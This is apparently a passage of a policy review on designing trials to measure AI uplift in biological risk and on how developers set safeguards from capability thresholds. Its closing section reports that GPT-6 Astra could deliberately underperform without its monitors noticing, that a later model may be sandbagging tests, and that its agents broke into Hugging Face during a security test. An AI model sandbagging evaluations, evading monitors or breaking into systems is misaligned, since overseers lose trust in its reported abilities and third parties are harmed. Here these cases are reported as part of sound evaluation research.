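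Working scientists know how often experiments fail, but they learned in laboratories with colleagues and can't easily say how they would have managed without them. The same is true of the SecureBio scientists, who drew the opposite conclusion from their own laboratory experience. Such experience helps identify what might go wrong, but it is a poor way to estimate how many beginners would overcome those problems.

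The Active Site trial comes closer to testing how strong a barrier inexperience is, because its participants had no mentor. Of the 76 people with only the internet, 42 (55%) succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues say this was more than they anticipated, but they had used a figure of 53% when planning the trial, so it was less of a surprise than they suggest. People who think inexperience is a weak barrier can cite this result, but only five people in the group completed all three core tasks, which others can cite as evidence that the barrier is strong.

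The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Jia and colleagues ask whether an untrained person can learn to carry out laboratory procedures, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks whether an organisation can build and sustain a whole weapons programme. Findings on one question, such as a novice's success at cell culture or a Soviet factory's troubles, are therefore weak evidence on the other. A more direct test of the laboratory question would give some novices a mentor, others a model and the rest only the internet. It would show how much a mentor adds and how much of that a model can replace.

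## Designing a trial that could detect uplift

Hong and colleagues ran an eight-week trial with 153 participants, but their main result was too imprecise to tell whether the model could have halved or doubled the share of novices who completed the core sequence. Most uplift studies are smaller. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and some had fewer than 20. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists one laboratory study, by Anthropic, that had only eight participants. If researchers split eight people into two equal groups, the difference in success rates is statistically significant only if all four people in one group succeed and none in the other do.

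Planners set the number of participants and the threshold for significance, which both affect a trial's statistical power. Power also depends on how many people will succeed without a model and how many more will succeed with one, which planners have to guess.

### How many people a trial needs

The Active Site team guessed the success rate for each of the three core tasks. If the tasks were independent, those guesses implied that 13% of the internet-only group would complete all three. The team assumed that people who did well at cell culture would also tend to do well at virus production, which raised the estimate to 18.8%. Similar reasoning gave 40.4% for the group with AI models.

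To have a 90% chance of detecting that difference, the team calculated that it needed about 75 people per group. A textbook formula gives nearly the same answer. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with a model, the number of people in each group is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the 1.282 from requiring 90% power. The expression in square brackets measures how much results vary by chance. The difference between the groups is squared, so detecting an effect half as large requires roughly four times as many people.

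| Assumed success rates | Internet only | With models | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | about 72 |
| Forecasters' expectation | 12% | 27% | about 115 |
| Doubling of the rate actually observed | 6.6% | 13.2% | about 346 |

These numbers are illustrative, because the formula is approximate and becomes less reliable when successes are rare. But they show how much the required sample size depends on the guesses. A trial able to detect a doubling from 6.6% would have needed more than four times as many participants as Active Site recruited.

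Hong and colleagues later calculated their trial's power from the internet-only group's actual success rate. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would have meant an increase from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, an increase to about 17%. Five of the 76 people in the internet-only group finished, so at least 13 of the 77 with models would have had to finish for the result to be significant. If models had doubled the success rate, about ten would have finished on average.

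The trial was small even for detecting the difference it observed in cell culture. If the true rates were the observed 55.3% and 68.8%, a trial would need about 217 people per group for 90% power.

The stricter threshold of 0.005 in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would require about 74% more participants on the same one-sided test. The guidelines also cite evidence that effects in the social and behavioural sciences are typically less than half as large in repeat studies as in the originals. Planners who base their sample size on a published effect may therefore recruit only a quarter of the people they need.

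A developer or government that wants reassurance needs to rule out a large effect, so the width of the confidence interval matters more than power. The Active Site trial estimated the difference in completion to within about 8 percentage points either way. If about 6% of each group finish, narrowing that margin to 5 points would require about 170 people per group, and narrowing it to 3 points would require about 480.

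### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of its result. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

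| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain, but the same order appeared in more than 75% of simulated resamples of the data.

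Virologists know the work best but made the least accurate forecasts. Their median forecasts imply the smallest relative advantage for models, a factor of about 1.3, compared with 2 for superforecasters and more than 2 for the whole sample. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed, but virologists seem to have overestimated novices more than they overestimated AI. Planners who ask specialists how hard a task is should probably expect the same bias. Hong and colleagues report that expert advice and pilot tests had made their own tasks look easier than they were.

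If the median forecasts had been right, the trial would have had roughly a 77% chance of detecting the effect. So its power was low mainly because its designers, like most specialists, misjudged how hard the tasks were.

Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials. But a pilot has to be quite large to help. If three of 40 people in a pilot finish, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, which includes the 18.8% that Active Site's planners assumed. Medical researchers sometimes check the overall success rate partway through a trial, without looking at which group is ahead, and recruit more people if the rate is too low. Active Site couldn't easily have done this because all its participants started together.

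The survey also asked, before the result was known, how a trial result would change respondents' estimates of risk. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion in damage. They said they would raise this to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. These answers are opinions, but collecting them in advance makes it harder for people to dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards. After learning the actual result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

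The same respondents expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, and the internet-only rate stays at 6.6%, even the 2030 trial would need about 700 people per group. They may have overcorrected, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' advice on one of the hardest steps had improved considerably by late 2026.

### Learning more when few people finish

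An effect on a common outcome is much easier to detect than an effect on a rare one. By the same formula, detecting a doubling from 3% to 6% requires more than 800 people per group, while detecting a doubling from 30% to 60% requires 43. Researchers who expect few people to finish can therefore learn more by measuring how far each participant gets.

The simplest way to measure partial progress is to register a milestone for each task, as Active Site did. A milestone is most useful if about half of the control group reaches it. Hong and colleagues placed theirs late in each task, and only 13% of participants reached the one for virus production. Treating a milestone as evidence of uplift also assumes that people who reach it are closer to success. That may be false if a model helps them move quickly in the wrong direction, as happened to participants who promptly requested the wrong pieces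 of DNA.

An ordinal model uses every step rather than one milestone. It records the furthest step each person reached and estimates a single odds ratio for getting further. If x is 1 for people with models and 0 for the others, then for each step k

log odds of reaching step k or beyond = aₖ + b·x

The values aₖ describe how hard each step is to reach, and b describes the effect of the AI model. Suppose that with the internet alone, 80% of people start a task, 50% get halfway and 10% finish. An odds ratio of 2 would raise these shares to 89%, 67% and 18%. All participants contribute information about b, including those who never come close to finishing.

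The method assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every step (the proportional-odds assumption), which would be false if AI models helped people start the task but not finish it. In the Active Site trial, the odds of reaching the cloning milestone were about 1.3 times as high with AI models, while the odds of completing the task were about 0.8 times as high. Chance could explain the reversal, but if it is real, a single odds ratio for cloning describes neither part of the task well. An ordinal model also depends on the steps being in the right order and correctly recorded, which the reanalysis of the cloning data called into question.

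A trial can also measure how long people take to succeed. A yes-or-no analysis loses useful information by counting success in week 3 the same as success in week 8. For cell culture, the yes-or-no comparison gave a P value of 0.059, while the log-rank test, a standard way to compare successes over time, gave 0.012.

Timing can't make up for a lack of successes, though. For the core sequence, the average time to completion was 51.9 days with the internet alone and 52.0 days with models. These averages are almost identical because nearly everyone failed to finish and was counted as taking the full 53 days. Analyses of timing also usually assume that people who leave early would have done about as well as similar people who stay. If participants can work on several tasks at once, these analyses usually assume as well that both groups give the tasks similar priority.

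Finally, researchers can combine the evidence from several tasks in a hierarchical model. Hong and colleagues used one for their estimate that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. In simplified form, the model for person i and task j is

log odds of success = aⱼ + uᵢ + bⱼ·x

where aⱼ reflects how easy the task is, uᵢ is the person's general ability and bⱼ is the effect of AI on that task. Instead of estimating each bⱼ separately, the analyst assumes that they all come from one distribution with a common average. If models seem to help with four tasks and hurt on a fifth, the method treats part of the fifth result as bad luck and moves the estimate towards the others. This makes all the estimates more stable, especially for tasks where few people succeed.

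Pooling the tasks assumes that they are similar enough for results on one to be informative about the others. It is debatable whether a benefit in growing cells is evidence of a benefit in designing DNA, and five tasks are too few to show how much the effects vary. Hong and colleagues compared versions of their statistical model by how well each predicted results left out of the calculation. Allowing for differences in individual ability improved the score from about −363 to −309, while pooling the tasks improved it only from −310.8 to −309.0. The data therefore strongly support the view that some participants were better at all the tasks, but give little reason to prefer pooling the tasks to treating them separately.

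Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Researchers could therefore increase a trial's power with little extra effort by testing reasoning at the start. They could then balance the groups on the scores and adjust for them in the analysis, which removes some of the random variation. Active Site gave the test at the end, when some participants had already left.

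All these methods give the analyst choices, so they are most convincing if the team preregisters them. Active Site added its hierarchical model late, but the next team can preregister a similar one.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Random assignment makes two groups comparable only at the beginning, so the safest analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group, even people who drop out. In Active Site's trial, two people in the group given access to models withdrew within 48 hours without ever using one, and the main analysis still counted them as failures in that group. This kind of analysis measures the effect of offering people access to AI, whether or not they use it.

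An independent committee decided who qualified for the per-protocol analysis, which included only full attenders, without knowing which group each person was in. This prevented favouritism, but dropouts could still distort the result if different kinds of people left each group. Suppose each group has 100 people, 50 of whom would succeed with or without a model, and the models' bad advice frustrates 20 people who would have failed into quitting. Among those who stay, the success rate would be 62.5% (50 out of 80) with models and 50% (50 out of 100) without, so useless models would appear to help. Researchers should report both analyses, and trust the per-protocol result less the more people have left.

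Blinding is only partly possible, because participants will almost certainly notice whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations of it may affect how hard they try. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can treat such expectations either as a source of error or as part of how people really use AI. Researchers estimating real-world effects would want to include the influence of expectations, whereas those comparing models' abilities would not. To compare models, researchers can give participants an old or a new one through the same interface without telling them which. This removes most of the problem, but the trial then measures how much the new model improves on the old one rather than on the internet alone.

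The control group also has to avoid using AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with drug trials, where people in the control group usually can't get the drug elsewhere. If a share c of the control group secretly uses models and benefits fully, the observed difference shrinks to (1 − c) times its true size, and the trial needs about 1/(1 − c)² times as many people to detect it. The trial needs 23% more participants if 10% of the control group cheats, and about twice as many if 30% does.

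Besides blocking AI tools, Active Site lent participants laptops and phones and kept the two groups in separate rooms. Interviewees also recommended monitoring, scheduling the groups at different times and offering an amnesty at the end, when people can admit breaking the rules without losing their pay. The researchers can then check whether excluding those people changes the result. Paskov and colleagues note that a bonus for success makes volunteers' motivation more realistic but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

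### Whom to test

Most laboratory trials of uplift have tested novices, who are arguably the wrong people to test. Trained people can ask a model better questions and notice when an answer is wrong, so models should become useful to them earlier than to beginners. If governments and developers wait for novices to succeed, they may notice the danger years late. Some past biological attacks also involved trained scientists. Such scientists may be held up by a few specific gaps in their knowledge, which models are well suited to fill.

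One argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass harm. In a population of 300 million, 200,000 of whom have a doctorate in biology, that would be about 300 people without the doctorate and 0.2 with it. Those experts would need to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as the others for the two groups to pose the same total risk.

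That is less implausible than it sounds, because 6.6% of novices in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks without AI, so even a perfect expert would be only 15 times as likely to succeed. But a whole project has many more steps, and the novice's disadvantage compounds with each one. The argument about numbers also leaves out people between novices and experts, such as biology graduates, who are numerous and better able than novices to use a model's advice.

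It seems best to study several groups, since results from novices are little guide to how much a model helps a graduate. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise, and measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. They add that a well-resourced team may gain less in relative terms because it is already capable, but a modest gain by such a team could matter more. Active Site says its method could extend to other skill levels, such as PhD students. In cybersecurity, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial with 157 participants that focused on people below expert level.

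METR expects trials with experts to be considerably harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for established procedures, and dual-use work needs closer oversight. It wants researchers to start piloting these trials now. The trials will also need different measures. If 90% of experts succeed at a task without AI, a model can raise the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, so the trial would have to measure speed, quality or the number of failed attempts.

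Experts also differ widely from one another, which adds random variation. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each person does one task with a model and a matched task without it, and half start with the model. If people's results on the two tasks correlate at 0.6, this design needs about a fifth as many participants as one with separate groups. But the tasks must be equally difficult, and people who start with the model may use what they learned from it in the second task.

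Testing whether an effect differs between groups takes many more participants than detecting the overall effect. Suppose a trial has equal numbers of novices and graduates, and just enough people to detect an overall effect of 10 percentage points. It would need about four times as many people to detect a 10-point difference between the effect on novices and the effect on graduates. Trials that find no difference between groups have usually been too small to detect one.

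No trial can recruit the people biosecurity researchers worry about most. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had to use stand-ins, such as students, whose motives and persistence may be quite different. The choice of volunteers therefore limits what even a large trial can show about the people of concern.

### How much practice to give

Researchers also have to decide how much experience participants should have with AI models. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that people conflate how well users do with a model today and how well they would do a few years after its release, once they had learned to use it.

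A trial of today's users should recruit people with typical experience and give them little training. A trial meant to show the most a model can do needs participants with a lot of practice. Most of the people whom McCaslin and colleagues consulted thought participants in such a trial should have training or already be familiar with AI. They warned that people can rely on models too much as well as too little, so training should also cover when to doubt an answer.

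Active Site's four-hour introduction included exercises with images and documents, but the examples were general rather than taken from the trial's tasks. Even so, many participants seem never to have sent the models an image. Showing participants how to photograph a failed experiment and ask about it might have worked better than more general advice, though nobody has tested this.

A better trial would also assign practice at random. Some participants could have a model and a brief introduction, others the same model and several weeks of coaching, and the rest only the internet. If coaching helped a lot, ordinary trials would be underestimating what models can do for a determined user. If it did not help, poor use of the models would be a less likely explanation for the disappointing results of 2025. The trial would need many participants, because coaching may add less than the model itself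 does.

### When models change faster than trials

A trial takes months to prepare, but METR estimates that developers have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The model may also change during the trial. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although it was nominally the same model.

Researchers can ask the developer to keep one model version available throughout the trial, so it is clear what they tested. Or they can add new models as they appear, as Active Site did, and measure the effect of having whatever is current. The comparison stays fair as long as everyone in the AI group gets each new model at the same time. But the result then combines the effects of several models, and most of a long trial may take place before the best one is available.

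A trial's write-up should state the limits of its result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes that every claim specify the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the period and the size of the effect. For the Active Site trial, the claim would be roughly that among adults in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 models changed the completion rate for three core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (−9.9 to +6.9) over eight weeks, compared with using the internet without AI. Applying the result to 2026 models or to graduates requires further evidence.

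The twice-yearly trials that METR proposes would run alongside the benchmarks that developers can apply to every model. They would show whether benchmark scores still indicate real performance. If decision-makers need constant evidence, a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models appear. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) takes the less demanding view that developers need a new uplift study only after a significant advance in capability. That saves effort, but somebody then has to recognise the advance, presumably from benchmarks whose link to real performance is in doubt.

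Testing several models together also saves participants. Three separate trials, each checking whether one model doubles a success rate of 6.6%, would need about 2,080 people in total. A single trial with one shared control group would need about 1,380, before correcting for the three comparisons. Reusing the control group from 2025 would save even more, but people's skills and the internet change, so a later control group might do better or worse than 6.6%.

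METR thinks the scarcest resource is staff who can run a laboratory trial well, rather than money, and favours permanent teams that AI companies could fund jointly. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's estimates of $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark can be reused, but models often overtake the experts within months, after which it can no longer provide reassurance. The interviewees suggested sharing tested tasks between teams, which would also make results easier to compare, and using AI agents to find flaws in a trial's design before people take part.

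A trial that finishes soon after a model's release could still miss part of the model's effect, because other companies may take months to build useful tools around it. METR's schedule also assumes that developers can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. A few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a model that runs on a company's own servers. But a developer can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download, so a trial would have to finish before the release to affect the decision to publish.

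## How developers use the evidence to set safeguards

Developers rarely have results from a laboratory trial of a new model when they decide how to release it. SecureBio, for example, received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, reported its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, which left no time for a trial like Active Site's. Developers rely instead on benchmarks, written plans and expert opinion, and several of the largest have published policies on how to act on the results.

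These policies use capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it needs stronger protection. Developers set the thresholds in advance, which makes it harder for them to adjust the standard to suit a model they want to sell. They then test each new model and judge whether it has reached a threshold.

Developers usually define their biology thresholds as descriptions rather than test scores. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, is the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. No trial can test that directly, so Anthropic has to judge from results on safer tasks whether a model has reached the threshold.

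### Showing and ruling out

Policies differ in what happens when the evidence can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a doubling of novices' success rate, and a trial estimates the risk ratio.

| Confidence interval for the risk ratio | Safeguards if the developer must show a crossing | Safeguards if it must rule one out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.5 | Ordinary | Ordinary |
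| 0.7 to 2.6 | Ordinary | Stronger |
| 2.3 to 4.0 | Stronger | Stronger |

The two rules disagree only in the middle row, but most uplift trials have been small enough to fall there. The rules also create opposite incentives for trial size. If stronger safeguards are required only when the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold, a small trial will usually leave the developer free to use ordinary ones. A developer that must instead rule out a crossing needs a large trial to avoid the stronger safeguards.

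### Anthropic's decisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took the second approach in 2025. It required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard than it had used for any earlier model, and said it didn't know whether the model needed that standard.

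Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter standard, but expected a successor might. It wanted to practise using the new protections before they became necessary, and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It ruled out the need for the next standard up for Opus 4.

According to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the evidence included trials with written plans, exercises with experts, virology questions and LAB-Bench. The novice trial's result was just below Anthropic's limit. The decision on safeguards therefore reflects Anthropic's uncertainty and does not show that Opus 4 could enable a novice to make a weapon.

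Anthropic has since become more definite about the lower threshold. It said it was treating Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September as having CB-1 capabilities, which leaves room for doubt. Also in September, it wrote that it judges Claude Mythos 5.1 to have them. No published laboratory trial had shown a clear benefit to novices in the meantime, so the change presumably reflects models' higher scores, better written plans and the opinions of experts who tested them.

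The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model would cross it by functionally replacing rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing such weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached a similar judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and in November it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

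Although it had doubts in both cases, Anthropic assumed that Opus 4 might have crossed the lower threshold but judged that Mythos 5 was below the higher one. The evidence may have been stronger for Mythos 5, but Anthropic's policy had also changed. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, explains that the policy version adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

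Anthropic also reworded CB-2. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier text was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new text requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new condition looks harder to meet, because a model might help an expert team considerably without being able to replace its best member.

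These judgements affect who can use which model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Once a developer assumes that its models can help people with basic training, more evidence of uplift in novices won't change the models' classification. Evidence that novices gain little could still justify relaxing the safeguards, which hinder legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. The change was not based on a new finding about novices, and Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work such as virology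 and toxicology.

### OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The 2025 version sets two capability levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole process without people. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI executives expected coming models to reach High and were particularly concerned about users with little scientific training.

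OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of biology tests for the High and Critical thresholds, along with "additional informational assessments". OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, "meet" the High threshold, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. This is firmer than Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.

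OpenAI defines its High level by the help a model gives novices, so the tests for it concern novices at least indirectly. In October 2026, OpenAI assessed GPT-Rosalind-6 with questions about protocols, laboratory errors and virology troubleshooting. A novice might well need help with such problems, although no novices take part in the tests.

Only one of the GPT-6.2 tests that Turner describes imitates a novice. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to question Astra with short, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might at an early stage. They found the model weak at devising creative or novel threats. Experts can recognise a promising idea that a beginner would miss, so their finding is somewhat reassuring about beginners. But only two experts took part, and short prompts don't test what a skilled user could get from the model. The exercise also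 concerned novel threats, while OpenAI's threshold for novices is about known ones.

The other tests Turner describes, including Bio-Probe, measure research ability. EUREKA-Bench asks the model to develop new methods in computational biology. In the laboratory simulation by Sequitur Research, Astra had to complete work that would take several weeks in a well-equipped facility, with no human guidance after the start. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning result on this test, so somebody will have to decide what the score means after seeing it. Setting thresholds in advance is supposed to prevent this.

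OpenAI has also acted before it was sure that a model had crossed a threshold, though in cybersecurity rather than biology. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI strengthened its internal safeguards when it determined that the model might reach that level. By the model's release in September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached it.

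### A numerical rule

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026 by researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, replaces much of this judgement with a numerical rule. The team tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for hypothetical attacks in one of four fields. The 139 people in the biology part had taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but had no degree in it.

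One group wrote their plans with the model, and another used only the internet. A third group started with the internet and revised their plans with the model on a second day. This design measures both "generative" uplift, the benefit of having the model from the start, and "revisionist" uplift, the improvement from using it to revise an existing plan. Experts rated the plans for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

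The model provides "material uplift" if at least one of these ratings passes two tests in both comparisons. The improvement must be statistically significant after correcting for the number of ratings, and it must be at least 10% of the scale, or one point on an 11-point scale. Suppose accuracy averages 4.0 for people with only the internet and 5.3 for people with the model. If those who revise their plans improve only from 4.0 to 4.6, the accuracy rating fails because the second improvement is less than one point.

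An overall finding of uplift requires three more things:

- Experts rate at least 10% of the sampled model-assisted work as expert-level or better.
- The model gave technical instruction in more than 70% of the model-assisted plans.
- The plans' estimated chances of success exceed limits derived from how far real plots got in the past.

In biology, 19% of the work reached expert level and 96% of the plans involved technical instruction. But the model provided no material uplift, and the estimated chances of success were below the limits. Only the radiological part met all the criteria. After the developers changed the model, it no longer met them in a repeat test.

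The framework states what evidence would count and how large an effect would matter, which few policies do. But it requires a developer to show uplift rather than rule it out, and the biology groups were small for showing it. The generative comparison had 49 people with the model and 90 without. If the standard deviation of the ratings was two points and the correction covered 30 ratings, a true improvement of one point would be statistically significant only about 37% of the time. The same rating would also have to pass the revisionist comparison. The study did not show material uplift in biology, but it could have missed it, so a developer with a precautionary policy might still want stronger safeguards.

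Requiring both comparisons could also hide a real danger, because a model might greatly help people who start with it but add little to a finished plan. In the revisionist comparison, some of the improvement may come from extra time rather than the model, because people had up to four more hours to revise their plans and nobody revised a plan without the model.

The researchers present their criteria as covering what most developers' policies require, but by their own comparison only Amazon's policy explicitly requires that a model help people succeed reliably in this area. A model could reach Anthropic's CB-1 by meaningfully helping someone, even if it didn't help people succeed reliably.

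### The case for precaution and the case against

The main argument for acting on benchmarks and small trials is that better evidence comes too late. Anthropic made its decision on Opus 4 a month before the Active Site trial began. Hong and colleagues published the trial's results the following February, but these were still too imprecise to settle the matter.

Others think such weak evidence can't support strong claims about risk. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on whether AI might increase biological risk, either through language models that provide information and help with planning or through specialised tools for designing biological materials. They found the research was at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. They concluded that the available literature did not suggest an immediate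 risk from the models of the time. They want researchers to specify how a model would lead to harm and then test each part of that account rigorously.

Much of their criticism of methods still applies, because developers' trials remain small and outsiders can't see the marking schemes. But their conclusion about models is out of date, since it concerns systems far weaker than those of 2026. Later studies have found large gains on written questions and protocols but no clear gain in a controlled laboratory trial, so the dispute about real-world risk remains open.

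Accepting that the evidence is thin doesn't settle what a developer should do, because the costs of the two possible mistakes differ. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, H the harm that stronger safeguards would prevent if it has, and C their cost if it hasn't. The safeguards are worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)C

If p is 10%, H has to be more than nine times C for precaution to be justified. People who worry about a pandemic will think H is far larger, so precaution seems justified to them even if the model is probably harmless. The argument is weaker if p is tiny, or if the safeguards block a lot of useful medical research. It also depends on a credible account of how the model would lead to harm, since otherwise it could justify any precaution against any technology. Peppin and colleagues' demand for better evidence is therefore compatible with temporary safeguards,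 provided developers collect that evidence and relax the safeguards if it is reassuring.

### Whether tests would catch a sudden jump

Precautions also depend on developers noticing when a model has become more dangerous. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold, but doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

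Recent biology scores have changed gradually. SecureBio found no distinct step change in GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about 61% on the VCT excluding refusals, about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. But a small change in scores could accompany a large change in what people can do if the model stops making the last few critical errors.

A model might also score below its ability on a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when researchers pushed it to underperform deliberately, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Mowshowitz worries that GPT-6.2 Astra may be underperforming, since it showed more signs of recognising tests and scored slightly lower on the biology tests for the High threshold. He doubts that the model has reached the Critical threshold in biology, but he isn't confident. The lower scores are weak evidence of deliberate underperformance, because small declines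 between versions are common.

A model's capabilities can jump a level from one release to the next, as happened in cybersecurity. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and GPT-6 Astra reached Critical. The company recognised this before releasing Astra, but only after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. Cybersecurity tests can give clearer results because an attack on a computer system either works or fails, whereas in biology a developer would have to infer a similar jump from written answers and plans.
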